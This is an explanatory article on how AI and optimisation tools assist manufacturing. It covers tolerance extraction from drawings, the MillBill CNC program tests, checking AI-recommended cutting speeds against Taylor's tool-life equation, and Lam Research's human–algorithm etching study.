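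Suppose a drawing calls for a 10 mm hole marked "Ø10 H7" to locate a steel pin. H7 is a standard tolerance code, and at this size it means the hole must measure between 10.000 and 10.015 mm. The model reads "Ø10" but misses "H7" and leaves the tolerance field blank, so the software fills in the drawing's general tolerance of ±0.2 mm. Following its rule for loose tolerances, the software recommends a single rough pass instead of drilling and then reaming or boring to the final size, as its rule for tight holes requires. The hole comes out at 10.08 mm, and the pin is loose.

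Every rule worked as intended. An inspector who measures the hole against the original drawing will reject it, but the hole will pass if the software also wrote the inspection sheet from the same fields. Khan and colleagues warn that a missing tolerance can lead to the wrong process, and they propose using the extracted fields to plan inspections as well.

The paper's sample output has a similar gap. The general-tolerance field is empty, although the notes field beside it contains "Unspecified Tolerance 0.050 mm". The same notes require grinding after plating. The model extracted this instruction correctly, but the published rule for that shaft has no input for it. The rule considers the shaft's diameter, tolerance and surface finish, and recommends rough turning and finish turning without mentioning grinding.

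A tool can also read a tolerance correctly but attach it to the wrong hole. The system in *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features* scores possible matches with fixed engineering rules and uses a model to choose between close candidates. On 20 parts, 84% of its links between callouts and features were correct, and it found 90% of the links that experts had made. Only 44% of its links were correct without the rules, and it found only 54% of the experts' links without the model. The parts had almost no geometric tolerances, so that harder case remains untested.

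This system lists the callouts it could not place and sends them to a person. A planning tool should treat a blank tolerance the same way, as a question for the engineer. Filling it with the default is what spoiled the pin hole. (Tools that plan machining directly from a 3D model avoid the reading problem, but still need the tolerances from somewhere.)

### Trying commercial assistants

Buyers have little independent evidence about commercial DFM assistants. For an August 2026 article, *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, the CAD journalist Ralph Grabowski tried to test four products and got access to two. He could not test LeoAI or Bananaz, the two that advertise help with manufacturability. LeoAI required $99 in advance, and neither company responded to his requests.

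In Onshape, a browser-based CAD program, Grabowski selected a part and asked the AI Advisor how thick it should be. The assistant recommended Onshape's Thickness Analysis tool in a long answer that linked to a general video about new features. When he asked where the tool was, he got another paragraph and a link to the help file. The assistant answers from Onshape's documentation, so it had no basis for choosing a thickness, which depends on the load, the material and the process. Recommending a measuring tool was reasonable, but the advice was badly delivered.

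He asked the other product, AdamCAD, to model a lock washer with each of four AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro modeled it correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 were faster but produced inaccurate shapes, and he gave up on Kimi K2.6 after an hour. One washer is too small a test to rank the models, and newer versions have since replaced some of them. But the same product can produce a right or wrong part depending on which model the user selects, so a company that tests an assistant should record which model it used and repeat the test when the model changes.

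### False alarms and missed faults

Even a fairly accurate DFM tool can produce mostly false alarms, because most features on most drawings are fine. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 features in a set of drawings are faulty. A tool that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound features would flag 18 faulty features and 49 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
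| Faulty features | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound features | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) point to real faults. In a more mature design with 5 faults per 1,000 features, the same tool would raise about 54 flags, of which 4 or 5 would be correct. After dismissing a dozen false alarms, a reviewer may well dismiss a correct flag too.

The tool is right about 949 of the 1,000 features, or 94.9%, but this overall accuracy doesn't show how well it does on faults and sound features separately. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about 980 features and catch no faults. Before buying, a company should ask for the share of faults the tool catches and the share of sound features it flags, both measured on drawings like its own.

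A reviewer who looks only at the flags has 67 features to check instead of 1,000, but will not find the two faults the AI missed. Leaving a feature unflagged amounts to recommending it as sound, and a reviewer who accepts that recommendation for a faulty feature is over-relying on the AI.

Random spot checks help little. If the reviewer also examines 50 of the 933 unflagged features at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two faults is about 10%. The reviewer should instead choose features where the tool is likely to fail and check them against the drawing itself, whether or not the tool has flagged them. These include holes with tight tolerances, pockets whose depth and radius are in different views, and anything that depends on a general note.

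## Planning how to machine a part: the MillBill tests

Once the drawing is correct, the shop needs a process plan, which CAM software turns into G-code, the usual language of CNC programs. The command "G1 X40 Y0 F300", for example, moves the cutter in a straight line to X = 40 mm, Y = 0 at 300 mm a minute. A program can have thousands of these commands, and a single X4 in place of X40 can send the cutter through the part.

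Language models can write G-code. *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining* (Šket, Potočnik and colleagues, 2025) studied how two early ChatGPT models wrote it for three-axis machines, which move the cutter along three straight directions. Hoang and colleagues criticise such systems for treating CNC programming as text generation with little grounding in physics. *MillBill* (2026) instead tests a system in which a language model chooses the operations and cutters, and conventional software calculates every coordinate.

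MillBill produces a complete program, so it counts as an advisory tool only if a person must approve the program before a machine runs it. Brooks (2026), in *The Future of Machining*, describes this arrangement, in which AI prepares the program package and engineers remain responsible for validating it. In the MillBill tests, nobody reviewed the programs and no machine ran them. The results are evidence about the quality of the plans in simulation, but can't show whether an engineer would spot a bad one.

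### From a 3D model to a program

MillBill starts with a 3D model of the part, a model of the stock (the block, bar or casting that the shop will cut) and the name of the material. A neural network labels each face of the part as belonging to a hole, pocket, slot or other feature. Ordinary geometry software then measures each feature, so a hole's diameter comes from the 3D model, not the network.

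The software next chooses which of six sides to cut from. Each side means a separate setup, because the machinist has to turn the part and clamp it again. A side is useful only if a cutter can reach the metal from there, and the holder that grips the cutter gets in the way. MillBill tests whether:

height of the surrounding part − height of the point to cut ≤ length of cutter below the holder

"Surrounding" means within the distance the holder extends beyond the cutter. MillBill assumes a holder 40 mm wide, which extends 17 mm beyond a 6 mm cutter on every side. If that cutter sticks out 25 mm from the holder, it can't reach the floor of a narrow pocket 30 mm deep, because the holder hits the top of the part first. A test based only on visibility would accept this setup, because the floor is visible from above.

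The software then gives a language model a standard plan for each setup: cut the reference faces, rough out the features, finish them, drill and thread the holes, and remove the sharp edges (deburring). The model is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that a company can run on its own computers to keep its designs in-house. It looks up machining guidelines and revises the plan. Every cutter must come from a library of 75, and speeds and feeds must stay within the machine's range. The software moves any step that breaks a fixed rule, for example by finishing a pocket before roughing it.

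Algorithms then generate the toolpaths and the G-code, and a simulator works out what metal the cutter would remove. It examines 600,000 points on the designed surface, looking for leftover metal above each point and missing metal below it. The score is:

score = surface area within tolerance ÷ total surface area

The tolerance in the main test was 0.1 mm in either direction.

Finally, the software corrects the errors it can, for example by adding passes with a smaller cutter where metal remains. It sends the other errors to the language model, along with the feature and operation where each occurred. The model picks from a fixed list of changes, such as a different cutter or a shallower cut. The software then rebuilds the program and simulates it again. It allows at most three builds per setup and keeps the best one.

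In the first build of one part, 92.5% of the surface was within tolerance and the other 7.5% was cut too deeply. The model then dropped the deburring pass, and the second build reached 99.9% with no damage. The program was still incomplete in two ways that the score didn't reflect. Someone would have to deburr the part by hand, and the software had skipped the planned milling of the fillets (rounded corners) because it had no toolpath for that operation.

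### The test on 100 parts

The developers took 100 parts from GrabCAD, a site where engineers share 3D models, and gave each a realistic stock. Most were steel or aluminium, with some titanium and plastic, and 90 needed more than one setup. The developers excluded parts if more than 0.5% of the material to be removed was out of reach of any three-axis cutter. The scores therefore cover only parts that a shop could mill, though a tool would also have to recognise parts that a shop couldn't.

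For comparison, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote their own programs. They could write and run Python to calculate the geometry. The table also includes two cut-down versions of MillBill.

| How the program was produced | Surface within 0.1 mm | Cut too deep | Metal left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
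| MillBill cutting from the top only | 66.4% | 0.58% | 33.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |

The comparison favoured MillBill. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a budget of $2 and 80 turns per part, worked at medium reasoning effort and got no feedback on their programs. MillBill had up to three hours per part on four data-centre graphics processors, though it took 16 minutes on average. It also got feedback from the same simulator that produced the final scores, so it could correct errors that would have lowered its score. With only one build, MillBill scored 95.6%, which cuts its lead over GPT-6 Astra from 3.1 percentage points to 1.3.

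Working alone, the small model Qwen3.8-27B produced valid G-code for only 82 parts, even with two rounds of feedback and up to four hours per part. On those parts, its programs left 7.9% of the surface within tolerance, less than the 10.6% on the uncut stock.

The averages also don't show how differently MillBill and GPT-6 Astra failed. Of the 99 parts with scores for both, GPT-6 Astra did better on 52, MillBill did better on 42, and they tied on 5. GPT-6 Astra reached 100.0% on 29 parts and MillBill on one, but GPT-6 Astra also fell below 90% on 18 parts, compared with 5 for MillBill. On one of those 18, GPT-6 Astra left only 1.1% of the surface within tolerance, and that part accounts for nearly a third of the gap between the averages.

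Many of the bad failures probably came from turning the part over. According to *MillBill*, the models that wrote their own programs mainly made mistakes when converting coordinates for cuts from the side and allowing for the size of the tool. Consistent with this, GPT-6 Astra averaged 98.9% on the ten parts that MillBill cut from a single side, while MillBill averaged 95.4%. Ten parts is a small sample, but a shop that mills mostly simple plates might get better programs from GPT-6 Astra than from MillBill.

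A shop that simulates every program would also catch a part with 1.1% of its surface correct, and could then run the model again or give the job to a programmer. GPT-6 Astra's average therefore understates how useful it could be to a shop with a good simulator.

The ranking changes with the tolerance too. When the developers rescored the same programs at 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead, with 90.2% to MillBill's 89.3%. Both had been asked for 0.1 mm, so this doesn't show which would do better if asked for the tighter limit.

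### How much the language model added

Without a language model, the standard plan and the software's own corrections scored 97.0%. Adding the model raised the average score by 0.35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.68. It improved 43 parts, made 23 worse and left 34 unchanged. The model also reduced the area cut too deep, but the entire reduction came from the ten single-setup parts. On the other 90, that area was 0.46% with the model and 0.45% without it.

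The choice of sides mattered far more, since cutting only from the top lowered the score to 66.4%. Repeating the build added almost two points. Most of MillBill's value in this test therefore lies in its written rules, geometry software and simulator. These tools do nearly as well with no language model, so the jump from 7.9% to 97.4% doesn't prove what a small model can do with good tools. A company considering a similar product should ask the vendor for results with the language model switched off.

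The test may undervalue the model. The score measures only shape, so a plan that takes twice as long or wears out cutters is rated the same as a better one. MillBill can also use its language model to read drawing notes, such as a thread or a tight fit, and match them to holes, but the test didn't cover this because each part came only as a 3D model, a stock and a material. Nobody tried a stronger model in Qwen's place. GPT-6 Astra, choosing operations inside MillBill, might add more than 0.35 points, although the standard plan already scores 97.0%, which leaves little room to improve.

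### What a score of 97% can hide

A part with 97% of its surface within tolerance may still be scrap. For example, if the L-shaped bracket has two 80 mm legs and a 22 mm hole for the motor in one of them, its surface area is about 14,000 mm². The wall of the hole is about 415 mm² of that, or 3%, so a bracket with a ruined hole scores 97% if every other surface is perfect.

The 0.1 mm limit is also too loose for a hole like this. The motor needs a diameter within 0.02 mm of 22 mm. A 22.15 mm hole is 0.15 mm too wide, but its wall is only 0.075 mm out of place, so MillBill's simulator would pass the whole wall. A reviewer has to check each important surface against its own tolerance, whatever the overall score.

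A gouge is usually worse than leftover metal because it cuts into the finished surface and removes metal the part needs. A deep gouge usually means welding or starting again. A machinist can remove leftover metal with another pass, though this is a nuisance if the part has already left the clamp and has to go back in exactly the same position. MillBill accounts for this difference when it picks the best build, comparing safety warnings first, then gouged area, then the score. A person looking at the simulated part can use the same order.

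### What a person still has to check

Reading the list of operations is a weak check, because the same list can lead to very different parts. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CNCGEN*, trained a system that predicts both operations and toolpaths. They then removed the component that gives the toolpath generator information about the metal left after earlier cuts. The share of parts with a fully correct sequence of operations barely changed, from 82.9% to 82.6%. But a 0-to-1 score for removing the right metal fell from 0.90 to 0.31, and the volume wrongly cut from the part doubled.

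The reviewer therefore needs to look at the simulated part and know what the simulation leaves out. *MillBill* lists the gaps in its simulator, and each is something for the reviewer to check.

| Missing from the simulation | What can go wrong | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | The part slips, or has nothing left to grip once turned over | How the machinist will hold the part in each setup |
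| Fixtures and the tool holder | The cutter or holder hits a clamp or the part | A machine simulation with the real clamps and holders |
| The machine's travel | The cutter can't reach the far end of the part | The size of the part and its clamps against the machine's limits |
| Bending of the cutter | Walls come out the wrong size | Long, thin cutters in the plan; the walls of the first part |
| Vibration | A rough surface or a broken cutter | The sound and finish of a trial cut |
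| Wear | Later parts drift out of tolerance | Measurements taken through the batch |
| Threads | A thread is missing or the wrong size | The drilled hole, the tap and a thread gauge |

The 3 mm cutter in the earlier pocket example bends 0.19 mm under a force of 50 newtons, almost twice the permitted error of 0.1 mm. The simulator treats the cutter as rigid, so it could report a perfect wall when the real one is out of tolerance. Whether the force reaches 50 newtons depends largely on the cutting data.

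Machine size is a clearer case. Six of the 100 parts were longer than the travel of a typical three-axis machine, the longest at 1.84 metres. MillBill wrote programs for all six and averaged 98.8% on them, higher than its overall score.

Other software can fill some of these gaps. Onshape offers a machine simulation that includes the vises, clamps and custom fixtures, checks the travel of each axis and stops at a collision. But somebody has to model the clamps and put them where the machinist will. Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, proposes proving mathematically that the tool, with some padding around it for uncertainty, never enters space occupied by anything else. If the proof failed, the language model would be given a box of space to avoid. The proof would cover only the modelled workspace, and Lee notes that a logically sound toolpath can cause a collision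 if the fixture or stock size changes.

The machine can also differ from the simulation. ModuleWorks' *Real time collision avoidance on the CNC controller* says this happens when the machine interprets a command differently or the operator loads a tool of another size. MTDCNC's *Reducing Costly CNC Programming Mistakes* (2026) adds errors in the work offset, the setting for where the part sits in the machine. ModuleWorks sells collision-avoidance software and has an interest in stressing these risks, but an operator can easily type in a wrong offset, and a simulation run beforehand would not show it. *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (Johann, 2026) shows that some machines now have a camera that monitors the working area before cutting starts. On machines without one, the machinist has to check that the clamps, tools and offset match those the program was written for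 before pressing start.

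## Recommending cutting speeds and other process values

A cutter can follow the right path and still wear out in minutes because it is turning too fast. MillBill's score measures only shape, so it would not show this.

Cutting speed is how fast the cutter's edge moves through the metal, usually in metres per minute. The machine needs a spindle speed in revolutions per minute (rpm). Each turn moves a point on the edge by π times the cutter's diameter, so with the diameter in millimetres:

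spindle speed = 1000 × cutting speed ÷ (π × cutter diameter)

At 60 m/min, a 10 mm cutter should turn at about 1,910 rpm. The spindle speed then sets the feed rate, which is how fast the cutter advances:

feed rate = feed per tooth × number of teeth × spindle speed

If the cutter has four teeth and each takes 0.05 mm per revolution, the feed rate at 1,910 rpm is 382 mm a minute. The spindle speed is calculated from the cutting speed, so an error in the cutting speed also changes the feed rate.

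### What a wrong speed costs

The American engineer Frederick Taylor worked out in the early 1900s how cutting speed affects the life of a cutter:

cutting speed × (tool life)ⁿ = C

Tool life is in minutes, and C is a constant for a given cutter, metal and type of cut. The exponent n depends mostly on the cutter material. It is often around 0.25 for carbide, which makes tool life proportional to 1 ÷ speed⁴. Cutting 20% too fast therefore divides tool life by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so the cutter lasts about half as long. High-speed steel, a cheaper cutter material, has an exponent nearer 0.125, and the same mistake reduces its life to less than a quarter.

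Suppose a carbide cutter lasts 60 minutes at 60 m/min, and a batch of parts needs 600 minutes of cutting at that speed, so the shop uses ten cutters. If the software recommends 72 m/min instead, the cutting takes 500 minutes, but each cutter lasts 29 minutes and the shop needs about 17. If each cutter costs $40 and takes five minutes to change, and machine time costs $90 an hour, the batch costs about $180 more. The bigger danger is that the machinist will keep changing cutters every 60 minutes and make half the parts with a worn one.

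Confusing units can cause much larger errors. American handbooks give cutting speeds in surface feet per minute (SFM). If the software recommends 60 SFM and somebody types 60 into a metric field, the cutter runs at 60 m/min, or 197 SFM, which is 3.3 times too fast. By Taylor's equation, its life would fall by a factor of more than 100. The equation isn't accurate over such a large change in speed, but the cutter would certainly not last long.

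### Answering from memory

The simplest way to get a process value from a language model is to ask for it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*, tested 11 models on related facts about aircraft assembly, materials and structural steel. Most of the researchers were engineers at Chengdu Aircraft, a Chinese aircraft manufacturer. They had Google's Gemini write questions from textbooks and industry guidelines, and used 2,480 of them. Each question had six options, one or more of them correct, and a model had to select every correct option and no others.

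The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 50.8% of the questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 49.4% and GPT-4o got 44.0%. On the 500 materials questions, the top score was 42.9%.

The engineers used a second scoring system, which gave one point for each correct option and took away three for each wrong one. Under this rule, selecting an option raises the expected score only if that option is more than 75% likely to be correct. Three of the models had negative average scores on materials, so they would have scored higher by leaving every materials question blank.

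These models date from around 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The answer key is also uncertain, because experts reviewed only about 300 of the questions Gemini wrote. The test involved no cutting, so it can't show how often a wrong answer would have led to a bad part.

### ARKNESS: looking the value up

ARKNESS, an earlier system from the group behind the titanium rotor-blade tool, gives the model documents to work from. Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, describe how it turns the documents into a knowledge graph, a store of short facts that each link two things:

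1. Software converts the documents to plain text and splits them into paragraphs.
2. GPT-4o breaks each paragraph into facts such as "aluminium – can be – drilled", and attaches the passage that supports each one.
3. When someone asks a question, another model converts the question and every fact into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
4. The software picks the facts whose vectors are closest to the question's, and can follow links from those to related facts.
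5. A language model receives the question along with these facts and their passages, and writes the answer.

The measure of closeness in step 4 is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · e) ÷ (|q| × |e|)

Here q is the vector for the question and e is the vector for the fact. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It measures how similar the two pieces of text are, which is a weak guide to whether a value applies. For example, a sentence about drilling annealed steel is very similar to one about drilling hardened steel, but the two steels need different cutting speeds.

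The graph held 4,329 facts from nine documents, and 44% of the facts came from one Autodesk beginner's guide. GPT-4o also wrote the test questions from these documents, although the researchers call them "industry-curated". Some questions covered general knowledge, such as how a five-axis machine differs from a three-axis one. The "machining-specific" questions required numerical answers, such as the right feed for drilling a particular stainless steel.

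In a later, undated manuscript with the same title, Hoang and colleagues used 72 multiple-choice machining questions, up from 45, and improved the search so that it adjusts how many facts it retrieves. The table shows the share of questions each model got right. The example questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | 2025 test, no graph | Revised test, no graph | Revised test, with graph |
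|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.7% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 65.8% | 71.1% |

The graph raised every model's score in the revised test by 5 to 17 percentage points. In the 2025 test, the largest gain was 25 points, for Flash-Lite. General-knowledge scores rose less because most models already got about 90% of those questions right.

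The answer key came from the same documents as the graph, so the test shows that ARKNESS can usually find a value in its documents and report it. Even then, GPT-4o missed four of the 72 questions. The scores also depend heavily on the questions. When the researchers revised the test, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score without the graph rose from 27% to 81%, a far bigger change than adding the graph made in either version.

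ARKNESS is attractive partly because it can work with a small model on a shop's own computer. In the researchers' 2025 figures, the smallest Llama with the graph was about 58% accurate, against 67% for GPT-4o without the graph, although they claimed that the small model matched GPT-4o. In the revised test, Qwen with the graph did slightly better than GPT-4o without it.

The later manuscript also estimates the savings. The largest gain by any model, 16.6 points, would mean 166 fewer wrong recommendations per 1,000 decisions, or $74,700 at an assumed $450 each. The same calculation gives about $27,000 for the smallest Llama, which gained 6.1 points. Both figures assume that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question costs as much as a mistake on the shop floor and that nobody would have caught the error. The researchers didn't test the estimates by cutting parts.

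### What a citation proves

A source citation proves, at most, that the value was in a document. That is enough when the value is the same in every shop, and the engineer then has nothing more to check. For example, American shops number their small drills, and a size 82 drill is always 0.0125 inches across. All seven models gave this diameter when they had the graph. Without it, GPT-4o mini gave 0.4130 inches and the smallest Llama gave 0.820.

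The researchers also asked what speed to use for drilling 4140, a common alloy steel, and counted 90 surface feet per minute (SFM) as the correct answer. Without the graph, the models gave ranges, and five of the seven included 90. GPT-4o's range was 70 to 100 SFM for annealed 4140 with a high-speed steel drill. Flash-Lite's was 40 to 60 SFM for the same kind of drill in hardened steel. With the graph, every model's answer was 90 SFM, with no mention of the drill's material or the steel's hardness.

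Hoang and colleagues count a single value as an improvement over a range, because a machinist can use it directly. But the ranges came with conditions that the machinist needs. If the steel is hardened and the right speed is 60 SFM, then 90 SFM is 50% too fast, even though the citation would still be accurate. By Taylor's equation, the drill would last a fifth of its normal life with an exponent of 0.25, and about 4% with the 0.125 typical of high-speed steel.

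Engineers also need to check the units in a source. For milling brass, the answer key gives a chip load of 0.004 inches per revolution. Chip load normally means the feed per tooth, and most of the models gave it that way when they had no graph. On a cutter with four teeth, the two readings give feeds that differ by a factor of four.

Before using a value from a document, an engineer should compare the conditions it assumes with those in the shop.

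| Condition | Why the value may not fit |
|---|---|
| Cutter material | Carbide can often run several times as fast as high-speed steel |
| Hardness of the metal | The same alloy needs a slower speed once hardened |
| Length of cutter below the holder | A cutter that sticks out twice as far bends eight times as much |
| Clamping | A thin or loosely held part can vibrate or move at a feed that suits a solid block |
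| Coolant | A speed that assumes a flood of coolant can overheat a dry cutter |
| The machine | A 2 mm drill at 300 SFM needs about 14,600 rpm, more than many machines can reach |

The graph can also contain errors. When the researchers checked 400 of its facts by hand, the source text supported 338, or 84.5%. In a separate check, GPT-4o extracted only 71% of the facts that people found in the same passages, and a missing fact could be the condition that limits a speed. One diagram in the later manuscript includes a feed of 500 inches per revolution for polycarbonate, a clear plastic, which would move the cutter almost 13 metres per turn. Normal feeds are a few thousandths of an inch per revolution, so 500 was probably a cutting speed that was given the wrong unit.

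### Adding calculations and a critic

A simple check against physical limits would reject a feed of 500 inches per revolution. Hoang and colleagues built such checks into their rotor-blade tool, MAKA, in a critic component that reviews each draft recommendation. For example, the critic rejects a correction to the cutter's path that is too large or in the wrong direction. If a draft still fails after a fixed number of revisions, the critic sends it to a person with a list of the failed checks.

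The researchers tested the critic with six open models and 75 questions. In most attempts, they hid some of the information about which programs a question required. They scored every attempt from 0 to 1 on whether the system ran the right programs. The average score was 0.29 without the critic and 0.67 with it. When they hid information, the system recovered fully 61% of the time. This is good evidence that the critic can repair a badly planned calculation. However, the test did not include dangerous speeds or oversized corrections, so it doesn't show how often the critic would stop either.

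MAKA also has a knowledge graph built from four papers on machining titanium. The graph raised average accuracy on 75 multiple-choice questions from 47% to 57%.

One published example shows why a person should still check the advice. A user asked which of two simulated settings bent a blade less, one from Siemens's NX software and the other from machinists' practice.

| | Slower setting | Faster setting |
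|---|---|---|
| Cutting speed | 60 SFM | 240 SFM |
| Spindle speed | 917 rpm | 3,667 rpm |
| Feed per tooth | 0.0041 in | 0.0007 in |
| Feed rate | 22.8 in/min | 15.4 in/min |

The spindle speeds are correct for the quarter-inch cutter. MAKA recommended the faster setting because its set of images had the smaller minimum displacement, but the maximum displacement determines whether the blade is within tolerance. The lower feed rate would also make the cut take almost 50% longer.

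At four times the speed, Taylor's equation with an exponent of 0.25 gives 1/256 of the tool life. That figure isn't realistic, because the equation is unreliable over so wide a range and the thinner chips would reduce wear, but it does show that wear could easily matter more than bending. MAKA listed faster wear as a consideration, along with heat, vibration and coolant, but didn't estimate how much faster, which a machinist would want to know before changing the speed.

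MAKA is closer to real cutting than ARKNESS because its measurements came from real blades, but the researchers tested its corrections only in simulation.

Shops can also monitor tool wear while they cut. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies a cutter's wear from vibration and then has a language model write a report on whether to replace it. The language model may use only facts that the other software has already computed. In a blind comparison, experienced CNC engineers preferred its reports to ones from a basic fill-in template. An improved template made up most of the difference, so much of the benefit came from organising the evidence well rather than from the language model.

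### Two commercial designs

Siemens sells a feature for its NX software in which the programmer selects a face of a part and a language model produces three suggestions, each with operations, cutters and cutting data. *What's New in CAM for NX 2512*, by Siemens marketing manager Eckhoff, explains that the system uses a shop's historical data to match the shop's programming style, and that an expert must still choose among the suggestions. Eckhoff also writes that the feature dramatically reduces programming time, but gives no figures.

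A past job is better evidence than a general handbook in one respect, because the value comes from the shop's own machines. But a record that the shop used 60 m/min doesn't show that 60 was a good choice. The cutter may have worn out early, or the machinist may have turned the speed down at the machine without updating the program. If a shop has always cut too slowly, suggestions based on its history are likely to be too slow. All three suggestions could share this fault, so choosing the best of them is not a full check.

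*Can AI really set CNC cutting parameters?* (2026), from the British company CloudNC, describes software that calculates cutting data for each operation by combining physics models with what the company calls "hybrid AI". The software accounts for the material, the cutter and its holder, the clamping, the depth and width of the cut, and the machine's limits. It then shows what is limiting the recommendation, such as spindle power or bending of the cutter. The machinist can change a limit and recalculate, for example to favour tool life over speed.

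Software that shows which limit determined its recommendation gives the machinist something specific to check. If the limit is how much the cutter bends, a shorter cutter may allow a faster cut. If the limit is spindle power, but the part is thin and weakly clamped, the machinist has reason to suspect that someone described the clamping wrongly.

*MillBill* uses a similar physical model for its starting values, then lets the language model adjust them within the machine's limits. Those limits protect the machine more than the cutter. A 12,000 rpm spindle can run a 10 mm cutter at 377 m/min, which would quickly destroy a high-speed steel cutter machining steel.

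CloudNC says its software can shorten machining time and improve tool life, again without figures. Unlike ARKNESS, it has a video of its recommended settings cutting metal, but the company chose the cuts. Neither vendor's page cites an independent trial. *Comprehensive analysis of large language model capabilities in face milling operations* (Eniş, Soyer and colleagues, 2026) compared general language models with CAM software and simulations, and found that the models were promising but still needed operator input. Agreement with CAM software is useful, but it can't show how long a cutter will last.

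A shop can test the software's recommendations fairly cheaply. Before seeing them, an experienced machinist writes down the settings they would use. The shop then cuts the same part with each set of settings, using cutters and metal from the same batches, and records the time per part, the surface finish and the number of good parts each cutter makes. It should wear out several cutters with each set, because even identical cutters vary in how long they last.

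## Developing an etching process: engineers and algorithms at Lam Research

A single trial in chipmaking costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, the machine time and the electron microscopy, whereas a machine shop can try a new cutting speed on scrap. Chip engineers therefore usually develop a process with about a hundred trials, even though there are trillions of possible combinations of settings.

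Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, tested whether algorithms could reduce the cost of developing an etching process. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between people and three algorithms. The algorithms rarely beat the best engineer when they started from scratch. When the best algorithm took over partway through that engineer's work, the typical cost fell by half.

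### The task

The players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas that eats away the material a mask leaves exposed. Each recipe consisted of 11 machine settings, including pressure, two power levels, several gas flows and the wafer's temperature.

Recipes were tested in a simulator instead of on real wafers. For each recipe, the simulator produced a picture of the hole and six measurements, all of which had to meet their targets at once. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) reprint the targets in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*.

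| Measurement | Target |
|---|---|
| Depth of the hole | 2,250 to 2,750 nm |
| Etching rate | More than 100 nm a minute |
| Mask left at the end (from 750 nm) | More than 350 nm |
| Width at the top | 190 to 210 nm |
| Width at the top minus width near the bottom | −15 to 15 nm |
| Greatest width | 190 to 210 nm |

The targets are hard to meet together because some of the gases that etch the hole also leave a film that protects the mask and the walls. Too much film can stop the etch, and too little lets the hole widen. Only about one in 33,000 randomly chosen recipes met every target.

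Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A batch of four cost $5,000. Running four recipes one at a time cost $8,000 but let the player learn from each result before choosing the next recipe.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

All three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a common form of the trial-based optimiser described earlier. After each trial, the software updates its statistical model of the results. For any untried recipe, the model predicts how far the result will be from the target and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then applies a fixed rule to both figures to choose the next recipe.

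The most successful algorithm, Algo3, used a rule called the lower confidence bound:

score = predicted distance from target − k × uncertainty

The algorithm next tests the recipe with the lowest score, and k sets how much it explores. Suppose recipe A has a predicted distance of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while recipe B has 0.40 and 0.20. With k = 1, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.20, so the algorithm tests B even though A has the lower predicted distance. Even if B turns out badly, the result improves the model's predictions for similar recipes.

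The other two algorithms used different models and a different rule. None of the three had any earlier data or any knowledge of plasma.

### The best engineer against the algorithms

Six of the players were process engineers with PhDs, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also played. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times because luck affects its results, and they generally stopped a run once it had cost as much as the best engineer had spent.

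That engineer, one of the three senior engineers, met the target for $105,000, which is what 84 recipes would cost in batches of four. The junior engineers spent roughly twice as much as the senior ones to make the same progress.

Only 13 of the 300 algorithm runs cost less than $105,000. Algo3 accounted for 11 of them, Algo2 for two and Algo1 for none. The researchers let one Algo2 run continue past the limit, and it met the target at $739,000.

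This was a demanding comparison for the algorithms. A run that the researchers stopped at $105,000 might still have beaten a junior engineer. The algorithms also ran one recipe per batch after a random start of 32 recipes, so each later trial cost $2,000, compared with $1,250 for a recipe in a batch of four. But a company that has a good senior engineer would want to know whether software can beat that person, and in this study it rarely did.

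### When to hand over

The researchers then tried a strategy they call "human first–computer last". They gave the algorithm the best engineer's results up to a certain point, and it chose every recipe from then on. They tested five handover points, labelled A (the earliest) to E.

The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting. In the figures that Gu and colleagues reprint, the senior engineers limited pressure to 12 to 30 millitorr, out of a possible 5 to 120. Random recipes within the narrower ranges met the target 0.27% of the time, about 90 times as often as within the full ranges. The researchers estimate that guessing within the narrower ranges would beat the engineer's cost 13% of the time. Algo3 did so 11% of the time without them, so narrowing the ranges helped at least as much as using the algorithm.

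The table shows the share of runs that cost less than the engineer working alone.

| Algorithm | No help | Handover at point A |
|---|---|---|
| Algo1 | Under 1% | 20% |
| Algo2 | 2% | 43% |
| Algo3 | 11% | 42% |

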